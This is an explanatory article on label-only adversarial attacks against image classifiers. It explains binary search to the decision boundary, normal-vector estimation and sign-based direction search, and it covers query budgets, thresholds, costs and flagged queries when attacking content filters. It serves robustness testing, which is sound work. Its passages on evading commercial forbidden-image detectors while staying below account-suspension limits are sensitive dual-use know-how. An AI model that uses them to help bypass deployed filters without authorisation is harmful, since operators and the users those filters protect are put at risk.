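# Label-only black-box attacks on image classifiers: the Triangle Attack, query budgets and the choice between querying and transfer

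## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

A label-only attack looks for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, using only the label the classifier returns. It is also called a decision-based or hard-label attack. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Testers use these attacks to measure robustness, meaning how much they have to change a picture before the classifier gets it wrong.

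### Benign inputs and adversarial examples

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 of these numbers, so it is a point in a space of 30,000 dimensions. A classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, dividing it into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

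*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a photograph that VGG-19, a neural network for recognising objects, correctly labels "tiger cat" but labels "bus" after slight changes to the pixel values. The original photograph is the benign input, x. The altered one is an adversarial example, because the network gets it wrong even though the change is small and a person still sees a cat. The perturbation, δ, is the difference between their pixel values, so the adversarial example is x + δ.

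Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 30,000 values of the small picture by 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.68. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to an image by shifting the image's values by 0.007. The change is invisible, since 0.007 on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explain the effect using a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Shifting every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by εmn. No value changes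 by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of values, and images have a great many. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its positive and negative effects on the score cancel on average. An attacker therefore has to find the right direction for the perturbation.

An untargeted attack on the tiger cat succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one label chosen in advance, called the target class (the target model is the classifier under test). In one targeted run, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards the picture of the cat. After about 10,000 predictions, the image looked to people like a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled it "Dalmatian".

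Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty grows with the number of classes. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 benign images from each of three collections and picked a random target class for each image. They then moved the image in a direction derived from a picture outside the target class, trying 200 distances. This produced the target label in 21% of trials on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 3.6% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on ImageNet (1,000 classes). Directions derived from a picture of the target class produced it in 39%, 12% and 10% of trials, respectively. This is a good reason to start a targeted attack from such a picture, as the Dalmatian run did.

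### What the tester can see

Attacks differ most in what comes back from the target model. Each input the tester sends, together with its answer, counts as one query.

| What the tester gets from the target model | Type of attack | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | White-box, or gradient-based | Computes which way to shift each pixel value |
| A score or probability for each class | Score-based | Nudges the input and notes which nudges lower the correct label's score |
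| The top label only | Label-only | Looks for places where the label changes |
| Nothing until the finished example goes in | Transfer | Builds the example on a surrogate, a model the tester fully controls |

A gradient gives, for every pixel value, how fast the classifier's error grows as that value rises. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network, and Goodfellow and colleagues needed only that pass to build their perturbation.

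The term "black-box" is used more loosely than the categories in the table. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses it for attackers who can query a model but know little or nothing else about it. It divides their attacks into score-based and decision-based, and covers transfer under a separate heading. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) counts transfer as black-box and notes that a recent survey does not. In "gray-box" cases, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the weights. Readers judging a robustness test described only as black-box therefore need to find out whether the tester had scores, labels or neither.

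Attacks that use only a classifier's yes-or-no answers are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spam filters and proved that, for linear classifiers with continuous features, a polynomial number of such answers is enough to find a message that gets through with close to the smallest possible change, without mapping the whole decision boundary. For deep networks, this line of work starts with the Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2018), which begins with a heavily altered image and shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong.

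They compared the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, with two gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and averaged the computation per image over 20 images. DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations, and the Carlini & Wagner attack used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used no gradients but needed 1.2 million predictions to converge, though far fewer to produce a perturbation that people cannot notice. Its final perturbations were about as small as those of the other two, with a median squared change per pixel value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini & Wagner. Later research has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries, which NIST calls the primary challenge of black-box attacks. NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

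### The label-only problem

Write f(x) for the label the target model returns for x. The untargeted problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label. The classifier labels the benign input x correctly, so any change of label is an error. For a targeted attack with target class t, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Pixel values must also stay within their valid range. In practice, an attack doesn't have to find the true minimum to succeed. Yuan and colleagues fix a perturbation threshold ε and a query budget Q, and the attack succeeds if it finds a δ no larger than ε within Q queries.

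When the classifier returns scores, the formula is nearly an ordinary optimisation problem. Suppose the cat picture scores 0.62 for "tiger cat" and 0.21 for "bus", a lead of 0.41. If the tester brightens a few pixels and the lead falls to 0.40, the drop gives the slope in that direction and shows that the change helps. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the tester can use to reduce the lead further.

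A classifier that returns only a label will usually answer "tiger cat" both before and after a small nudge to the image. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting objective as a step function, with one value wherever the label is right and another wherever it is wrong. The usual estimate of a slope, the change in the objective divided by the size of the nudge, is then exactly zero almost everywhere. The only exception is a nudge that crosses the decision boundary, which produces a jump whose size has no meaning. A method that follows slopes therefore can't use these estimates to choose a direction.

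Queries are informative mainly near the decision boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, note that labels typically change only there, which confines the search to a narrow region. If a tester takes small random sideways steps from a point on a roughly flat piece of the boundary, about half should produce a wrong label, so each answer gives real information about which side is which. The attack therefore has to reach the boundary first.

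### Finding the boundary by binary search

A toy classifier from Cheng and colleagues takes two numbers and returns label 1 if their squares add up to at least 0.4, and label 0 otherwise. Let the benign input be the origin, which has label 0. The tester picks a direction and moves outwards, so the only variable is the distance r from the origin. The label changes at r = √0.4, about 0.632, but the tester does not know this.

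A coarse search comes first. Queries at r = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 return label 0, and a query at 0.8 returns label 1. The boundary must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. From here the tester always queries the midpoint and keeps the half whose two ends have different labels:

| Query | r | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 and 0.65 |
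| 8 | 0.6375 | 1 | 0.625 and 0.6375 |
| 9 | 0.63125 | 0 | 0.63125 and 0.6375 |

Nine queries have narrowed the boundary's location to an interval of length 0.00625, and ten more would make that interval about a thousand times shorter. In general, narrowing an interval from length L to length τ takes log₂(L/τ) queries, rounded up, and requires no information about slope. The tester then keeps the outer end of the interval, here 0.6375, because the classifier mislabels that point but not the inner end.

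On a real classifier, the line may cross the boundary several times, and binary search may not find the nearest crossing. The coarse search reduces that risk, though it can still miss a stretch of wrong labels shorter than its step size. Many attacks skip the coarse search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, which is to try random noise or other images until one gets a wrong label, then run a binary search on the line between that image and the benign input.

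This gives the distance to the boundary in only one direction, and most directions give a larger distance than necessary. Cheng and colleagues therefore search for the direction with the smallest distance. For a direction θ, they define g(θ) as the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x), and minimize g over θ. Although f is a step function, g is usually continuous, so a small change in direction usually changes the distance only slightly. The attack can therefore use slopes again. Estimating them takes many queries, because each value of g requires a binary search and θ has as many dimensions as the image. Cheng and colleagues save some queries by starting each search from the previous distance and widening it in steps of 1% until the label changes.

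### Why test with so little information

One reason to study label-only attacks is that an outsider often sees only the label. Brendel and colleagues write that deployed systems rarely expose scores, citing face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants. Xu and colleagues say that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only a decision. Liu and colleagues say that some medical-imaging systems and commercial services deliberately withhold confidence scores, either for privacy or because mobile hardware is limited. These researchers build label-only attacks and so have an interest in the setting, and practice varies. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service that Brendel and colleagues attacked, did return confidence scores for the classes it identified, but their attack used only the labels. A tester should check whether a service returns scores before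 choosing a label-only attack, which is harder.

A second reason is that some operators hide the scores to protect the model. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends, as one control, rounding confidence values, giving coarse ranges or removing them entirely. This slows attacks, but OWASP concedes that an attacker can still estimate confidence by submitting slightly different inputs and watching whether the output changes. It advises operators to test how much risk the measure removes, and compares it to gradient masking, a fragile defence that obscures the signal an attack relies on but leaves the decision boundary largely unchanged.

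Defensive distillation is the standard example of gradient masking. The developer trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, so that in normal use its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and its gradients nearly vanish. This cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, which looked like robustness. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks and found small perturbations using only labels, where Goodfellow's gradient method failed. Converted from their squared figures, these perturbations were longer than on the ordinary network by about 8% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 50% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is real, but it is far less protection than the 0.5% success rate implied.

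Some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, have no gradient to mask because they classify by a long series of yes-or-no splits. Cheng and colleagues found imperceptible perturbations for such a model within 30,000 queries. For a neural network whose weights the tester holds, the choice between a white-box and a label-only attack depends on what the tester wants to learn. NIST says the main reason for white-box testing is to account for worst-case adversaries, whereas a label-only attack shows what an outsider could do with the labels the service returns.

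## Setting the query budget and the perturbation threshold

In a label-only test, the number of queries, the size of the perturbation and the share of images on which the attack succeeds depend on each other. Liu and colleagues ran an attack called RayS on ResNet-50, allowing no pixel value to change by more than 0.05. It succeeded on 16.5% of images with 50 queries each, 51% with 200, 89.5% with 1,000 and 100% with 5,000. A larger threshold also raised the success rate against Tencent's commercial image-labelling service, where the attack introduced in *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) succeeded on 33% of images at a threshold of 0.05 and 56% at 0.1.

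A tester should set the query budget and the perturbation threshold before the test, because someone who picks them afterwards can make the same classifier look fragile or robust.

### What each measure hides

The attack success rate is the share of benign inputs for which the attack meets the perturbation threshold within the query budget. Testers normally start only from images the model classifies correctly. The rate doesn't show how close the failures came to the threshold, or whether the successes took ten queries or nearly the whole budget.

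The measured success rate also depends on the sample. Liu and colleagues used 200 images per test, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about 3 points. In their ResNet-50 tests, the HopSkipJump attack succeeded on 20% of images with 300 queries but only 16.5% with 400. Extra queries can't undo a success, so the drop is probably due to chance variation between runs.

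Average and median query counts show how quickly an attack works, but researchers usually compute them only over successful runs. Yuan and colleagues compared RayS with their own attack, GuidedRay, in targeted tests on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 5,000 queries. The average counts were almost identical, although GuidedRay succeeded ten times as often. The last two columns below include failed runs, assuming that each used its full budget.

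| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 3.0% | 2,288 | 4,919 | 164,000 |
| GuidedRay | 30.4% | 2,287 | 4,175 | 13,700 |

The average number of queries per successful attack also rises with the budget, because a larger budget lets the attack succeed on harder images. For RayS on ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues report an average of 42 queries under a budget of 50, and 522 under a budget of 5,000. The median under the larger budget was 263, about half the average, because a few hard images took many queries. Reporting the number of queries at which an attack has succeeded on a fixed share of all images avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay had succeeded on 20% of images after 640 queries, and RayS after 1,329.

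The third common measure is a curve of the median perturbation against the number of queries. It needs no threshold, and it shows whether an attack is still improving. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, measured these median ℓ2 norms for targeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 79.0 | 41.7 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 64.3 | 34.6 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
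| AHA | 56.6 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

A ranking of attacks at one query budget may not hold at another. CGBA is the worst of the three attacks at 1,000 queries and the best at 20,000. In the untargeted tests, the curves for the Triangle Attack and SurFree, a rival attack, cross between 1,000 and 2,500 queries.

The median perturbation gives one point on the success curve, since half the images lie at or below it, but it doesn't show how badly the attack did on the harder half. In the untargeted tests, CGBA's median was 2.55 after 2,500 queries, so its success rate at the paper's threshold of 2.5 was just under 50%. HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reach that rate.

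Some papers summarize a curve by the area under it (AUC). Reza and colleagues use the curve of median perturbation, so a lower area is better, while Yuan and colleagues use the success curve, so a higher area is better. The area can hide the part of the curve that matters to a tester. In the untargeted ResNet-50 tests, the variant CGBA-H had a slightly better area than CGBA because it did better at the start, but CGBA had the smaller median perturbation at every budget from 2,500 queries up.

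### Putting thresholds on one scale

Papers state thresholds in different norms, and some use the root mean squared error (RMSE). For an image with n values, the RMSE is the ℓ2 norm divided by √n. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, RMSEs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 therefore equal ℓ2 norms of about 3.9, 19.4 and 38.8.

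An ℓ∞ threshold of ε sets only upper limits on the other two measures. If no value changes by more than ε, the RMSE is at most ε and the ℓ2 norm is at most ε√n. A perturbation reaches these limits when every value changes by exactly ε. RayS and GuidedRay change all values by the same amount, except those that would leave the valid range, so their perturbations come close to the limits. Perturbations from other attacks may stay well below them.

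An ℓ2 norm alone doesn't show how much each value changed. A norm of 2.5 could mean that every value changed by 0.0064, less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit image, or that six values went from 0 to 1 and the rest hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues set their ℓ2 threshold at √(0.001n), which is an RMSE of 0.032 for any image size. *RayS* (2020) uses ℓ∞ thresholds of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The table converts these and other thresholds for a 224 × 224 colour image.

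| Threshold | Where it comes from | ℓ2 norm | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 of 2.5 | Reza and colleagues, untargeted | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| RMSE of 0.01 | Worked example | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 of 12 | Reza and colleagues, targeted | 12 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 of √(0.001n) | Xu and colleagues | 12.3 | 0.032 |
| ℓ∞ of 0.05 | *RayS* and Liu and colleagues | at most 19.4 | at most 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ of 16/255 | Worked example | at most 24.3 | at most 0.063 |
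| RMSE of 0.1 | Worked example | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ of 0.2 | Yuan and colleagues, targeted | at most 77.6 | at most 0.2 |

The loosest of these thresholds allows about 30 times the RMSE of the strictest. An untargeted attack whose final perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 10 succeeds under Xu and colleagues' threshold but has four times the norm that Reza and colleagues allow.

Image size also affects the ℓ2 threshold, because a fixed threshold is stricter per pixel on larger images. Xu and colleagues attack one classifier that takes 299 × 299-pixel images, for which their formula gives a threshold of 16.4 instead of 12.3. The *RayS* threshold for CIFAR-10 limits the ℓ2 norm to 1.7 because those images have only 3,072 values. The same threshold would allow an ℓ2 norm of 12 on a 224 × 224 image.

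### How budgets fell

The Boundary Attack of 2017 needed 1.2 million predictions per image to converge. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, say that it takes over 100,000 queries to reliably find a small perturbation, and that later attacks cut the total by one to three orders of magnitude. One motive for using fewer queries was that real services limit them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) included such limits in its problem definition, and *A Geometry-Inspired Decision-Based Attack* (2019) noted that real image-recognition systems might restrict queries.

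Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Triangle Attack* that the usual number of queries had fallen from millions to thousands by 2021. They considered this still too many for most practical uses and tested their own attack with at most 1,000. In 2026 Liu and colleagues reported results for budgets as small as 5 queries, and with 50 queries per image their attack succeeded on 55% of images against ResNet-50. But large budgets remain in use. Reza and colleagues used up to 20,000 queries in 2023, as did Xu and colleagues in 2025 for targeted attacks.

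Better search explains only part of the drop from 1.2 million queries to 50, because the early attack was also designed to reach a much smaller perturbation. Its final perturbations had a median RMSE of about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one 8-bit brightness step. The 2026 result allows an RMSE of up to 0.05, about 160 times as much.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 too, with some tuning, and needed 4,555 queries to bring the median ℓ2 norm down to 10. HopSkipJump, a newer attack, needed 1,752. Here the looser target reduced the count by a factor of more than 200, and the newer method reduced it by a further factor of 2.6. A claim that attacks now need thousands of times fewer queries therefore requires old and new counts measured at the same threshold.

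### What a budget costs

A test on N images with a budget of Q queries each sends at most N × Q queries. For 200 images at 1,000 queries each, the maximum is 200,000. If the service charges p dollars per 1,000 queries and accepts r queries per second, using the full budget costs N × Q × p / 1,000 dollars and takes N × Q / r seconds.

The table assumes a price of $1 per 1,000 queries and a limit of one query per second. These are round numbers for illustration, and a tester should replace them with the current price and rate limit of the service being tested.

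| Budget per image | Queries for 200 images | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | $10 | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | $200 | 2.3 days |
| 20,000 | 4 million | $4,000 | 46 days |
| 1.2 million | 240 million | $240,000 | 7.6 years |

These are upper limits, because an attack can stop as soon as it meets the threshold. With RayS's figures on ResNet-50 at a budget of 1,000 (89.5% success, 312 queries per success on average), a test on 200 images would use about 77,000 queries rather than 200,000. Against a more robust model, more runs fail and the total rises towards the limit, so a tester should have the money and time for all 200,000.

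A high rate limit doesn't always make the test fast. In a binary search, each query depends on the previous answer, so the tester has to wait for each reply before sending the next one. Running several images in parallel shortens the test, up to the rate limit.

Query prices have limited the evidence on commercial systems. Debenedetti and colleagues say that the few earlier attacks on such systems used only 3 to 5 images because queries were expensive. With 5 images, one success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested four commercial services but compared their attack with only one rival, also because of the price. A tester with a fixed number of queries has to choose between more images and more queries per image. Spreading 200,000 queries over 1,000 images, at 200 each, gives a more precise success rate than using more queries on each of fewer images,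 but it tests a weaker attacker.

### Queries that cost more than others

The calculation above treats all queries alike, which is reasonable for a service that labels holiday photographs. A filter for malware or forbidden images is different. When it recognises an input as forbidden, the operator may slow down, suspend or close the account that sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues call such an input a flagged query and write the total cost as:

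cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. An attack on a filter starts from an input the filter should catch, so every query that returns the original, correct label is flagged.

To count flagged queries, they attacked ResNet-50 and treated each image's original label as the forbidden one. HopSkipJump's median of 1,752 queries included 953 flagged ones, or 54%. The share was 84% for the Boundary Attack. Counting only flagged queries can change how attacks compare. The Boundary Attack needed less than half as many queries as OPT, the direction-search attack of Cheng and colleagues (4,555 against 9,731), but about three quarters as many flagged ones (3,843 against 4,975). If unflagged queries matter little by comparison, the Boundary Attack loses most of its advantage over OPT.

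If a service closes an account after ten flagged inputs, an attack with half its queries flagged would lose the account after about 20 queries, whatever its nominal budget. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then add rate limits, block lists or human review. As a separate defence, services can also look for suspicious sequences of queries.

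An attacker can make fewer flagged queries by making more unflagged ones, but may need far more of them. In one case, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

The cost also depends on which system the tester queries. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial detector of sexual images that charges the same for every query, because its customers are expected to send such images. A social network that uses the same detector might ban a user for uploading them, so a test on the detector alone underestimates what the attack would cost on the network. Because c_flagged varies so much, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both query counts so that readers can apply their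 own costs.

### Fixing both limits before the test

1. Decide which attacker the test represents, and whether the attack is targeted. A stranger with a free account and a company with a large computing budget call for different query limits. Get the operator's written permission, and agree on what happens to the test account when the service flags an input.

2. Choose the perturbation threshold by looking at images. Alter a few at several sizes, ask people to label them, and keep to sizes at which they still give the correct label. Save the images in the format the service accepts before measuring them, because rounding to 8 bits changes the perturbation and can restore the correct label. Add a threshold from a published paper if the result is to be compared with that paper.

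3. Set the query budget from what the chosen attacker could afford, counting flagged queries separately. Then check that the tester can afford it too. At one query per second, three days allow about 259,000 queries, enough for 200 images at 1,000 each with some left over for a trial run and failed requests.

4. Draw the images at random from those the model classifies correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries, so a hand-picked set can make an attack look cheaper or dearer than it is.

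5. Run a trial on images that will not be in the final test, and see whether the success rate is still rising at the end of the budget. In Yuan and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's success rate rose from 3.5% at 500 queries to 51.8% at 5,000, so a test that stopped at 500 would have missed most of the successes. On a model that its developers had trained on adversarial examples, the rate went only from 0.9% to 1.2%. More queries would probably have helped little there, but a better attack did, since GuidedRay reached 5.7%. After the trial, write down the final limits and keep to them.

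6. For each image, record the smallest successful perturbation found so far after every query, and let the attack continue to the end of the budget even after it meets the threshold. This uses the full N × Q queries, but it lets the tester work out the success rate for any smaller budget and any threshold without running the test again. The exception is an attack that plans its search around the budget. GeoDA, for example, divides its queries between iterations according to the total, so it needs a separate run for each budget.

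## How label-only searches work

Most label-only attacks use their query budget in two stages. The tester first finds any image that the classifier mislabels and uses binary search to reach the decision boundary. The tester then tries changes that would bring this image closer to the benign input, and keeps those that leave the label wrong. The tester therefore has a mislabelled image throughout, and further queries only make its perturbation smaller. In a targeted attack, the label must also stay the target class throughout.

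Attacks differ mainly in how they select the next change to the image. Some try random changes, some estimate which way the boundary faces, some compare distances to the boundary in different directions, and some search along an arc.

### Choosing the starting point

An untargeted attack can start from almost any large disturbance of the image. Brendel and colleagues replace the image with random pixel values and draw again if the classifier returns the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) blends random noise into the benign image and raises its share until the label changes. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions and starts with the direction in which the boundary is closest.

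A targeted attack usually starts from an image of the target class. Chen and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily chosen image may trap the search in a bad local minimum, where no small change reduces the perturbation, although a much smaller one exists elsewhere.

Reza and colleagues measured how much a better starting picture helps. When they started from one random picture of the target class, the perturbation at the boundary had an ℓ2 norm of about 85, and finding it took about 20 queries. Trying 50 pictures and keeping the best cut the norm by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries. By comparison, HopSkipJump started from one random picture in their ResNet-50 tests, and its median norm was still 64 after 1,000 queries.

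The method adds only about two queries per picture, far fewer than a binary search for each would need. A tester can keep the number that low by querying each new direction once, at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier doesn't return the target class, the direction is probably no improvement and the tester can drop it. The method needs 50 pictures of the target class, which are easy to collect for "bee-eater" but perhaps not for one person's face.

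### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack makes a random sideways move and then a small move inwards:

1. Draw random noise and scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the benign input. Adjust the result so that the new image is exactly as far from the benign input as the old one, and query it.
2. If the label is still wrong, move the image towards the benign input by a fraction ε of the distance, and query again. If the label is wrong here too, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one.

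With a distance of 40 and an ε of 1%, a successful step brings the image to a distance of 39.6.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it goes. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the boundary bends noticeably over that distance, so the attack reduces δ. It also reduces ε when too many inward moves fail. The boundary usually looks flatter as the image gets closer to the benign input, and inward moves must be smaller and smaller to succeed. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

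Each query tests one random guess, and rejected guesses provide almost no information, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason the attack is inefficient. However, the attack is flexible because it needs only a yes-or-no test of success. Brendel and colleagues point out that a tester could define success as the correct class dropping out of the top few predictions, or as a speech recogniser's word error rate exceeding a set threshold.

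### Estimating the normal vector

HopSkipJump also uses the rejected guesses. It combines many labels to estimate the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side where the classifier's labels are wrong.

The tester takes a point on the boundary, makes B copies of it, shifts each copy by a small step in a random direction u, and queries them all. Let φ be +1 for a copy with a wrong label and −1 for a copy with the correct one. The estimate is the average of φu:

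(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

The search adds up the directions after reversing those that lead to the correct label. Every term therefore points at least slightly towards the wrong labels, and the sideways parts tend to cancel because they are random.

Four queries to the toy classifier with a circular boundary illustrate this. The benign input is the origin, the boundary point is (0.632, 0), and the true normal vector is (1, 0).

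| Direction of the shift, u | Label | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 1 (wrong) | +1 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (0.80, −0.60) | 1 (wrong) | +1 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | 0 (correct) | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| (−0.28, 0.96) | 0 (correct) | −1 | (0.28, −0.96) |

The average of the last column is (0.66, −0.12), about 10 degrees off the true direction. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average φ from each φ before multiplying. A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label is usually more common among the copies, and the subtraction reduces the random error from this imbalance.

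Let v be the estimate scaled to length 1, and x_t the boundary point in round t. The update has two parts:

x̃ = x_t + ξv

x_{t+1} = αx + (1 − α)x̃

The tester moves a distance ξ along v, deeper into the region of wrong labels. The tester first tries ξ equal to the current distance from x divided by √t, then halves it until x̃ has a wrong label. A binary search for α then brings the image back towards x until it meets the boundary again, usually at a closer point than before. Progress stops when the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the closest boundary point.

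HopSkipJump uses 100 copies in the first round and 100√t in round t. At the precision its paper sets, each binary search on a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 26 queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds. The copies within a round don't depend on each other's results, so the tester can save time by sending them all at once if the rate limit permits.

Chen and colleagues compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50. OPT is the direction-search attack from 2018. The table gives median ℓ2 norms:

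| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| OPT | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump did slightly better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack with 20,000, in both kinds of test.

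QEBA follows the same procedure but draws its random shifts from a smaller set of patterns. GeoDA instead treats the boundary as flat and searches from the benign input along the estimated normal vector until the label changes. If the boundary were flat and the estimate exact, this would give the smallest possible perturbation. Reza and colleagues note that when the boundary is strongly curved, a search along this line may miss the region of wrong labels.

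In untargeted tests on ResNet-50, GeoDA's median perturbation size was 8.4 after 1,000 queries, against 13.4 for HopSkipJump. The two were level at 7,500 queries, and by 20,000 HopSkipJump's median was smaller, at 1.8 against 2.2. GeoDA drew its perturbations from a low-frequency subspace and HopSkipJump did not, which probably explains part of GeoDA's early lead.

### Comparing distances in different directions

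OPT minimises g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ. To find out whether tilting θ helps, it picks a random vector u and a very small ε and computes:

(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) / ε × u

It then moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. Each new value of g takes tens of queries.

Sign-OPT uses one query to check only whether a tilt makes the distance to the boundary longer or shorter. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 20 in direction θ. The tester tilts θ slightly and queries the image at distance 20 in the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is now closer than 20, so the tilt helps. If the label is correct, the boundary is further away. Sign-OPT tests 200 random tilts, adds up the helpful ones and the reverse of the unhelpful ones, and moves θ in the resulting direction. It measures the distance precisely only after the move.

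Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT and OPT on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. With 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT found a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 3 for 50% of the images, and OPT did so for 14%. With 160,000 queries, the rates rose to 90% and 34%. The white-box Carlini & Wagner attack reached 80%.

A more elaborate way to combine the 200 answers, which looks for a single direction consistent with all of them, performed almost the same as the simple sum. This suggests that the answers contain too little information for a cleverer combination to help much. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump also performed similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In both attacks, each query reveals only which side of the boundary a slightly shifted image falls on.

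RayS narrows the choice of directions. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. This suits tests with an ℓ∞ threshold, which allow every value to change by the full threshold. RayS starts with all pluses, flips the signs in one half of the list and then the other, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

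RayS uses binary search to measure distances. ADBA avoids most of those queries by testing two flips at the current distance. If only one gives a wrong label, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it reduces the distance in steps until one no longer gives a wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, ADBA succeeded on 71% of images with 200 queries, against 51% for RayS. Both reached 100% with 5,000.

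ARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. Besides the current direction θ, it keeps a second direction m that accumulates the effect of earlier steps. It makes its queries at a point between the two:

θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm

The attack estimates the slope at θ̃ and uses the estimate to update both θ and m. The aim is to look ahead, so that the next step suits the boundary where the search is going.

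Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the algorithm converges faster than Sign-OPT when g is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's g may not be, so the proof doesn't establish that the algorithm is faster in practice. In targeted tests on Swin Transformer, an ImageNet classifier, momentum helped a great deal. After 20,000 queries, the mean ℓ2 norm was 7.0, compared with 20.0 for Sign-OPT. In untargeted tests on another classifier, Inception-v4, Sign-OPT was slightly better from 4,000 queries on.

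### Searching along an arc

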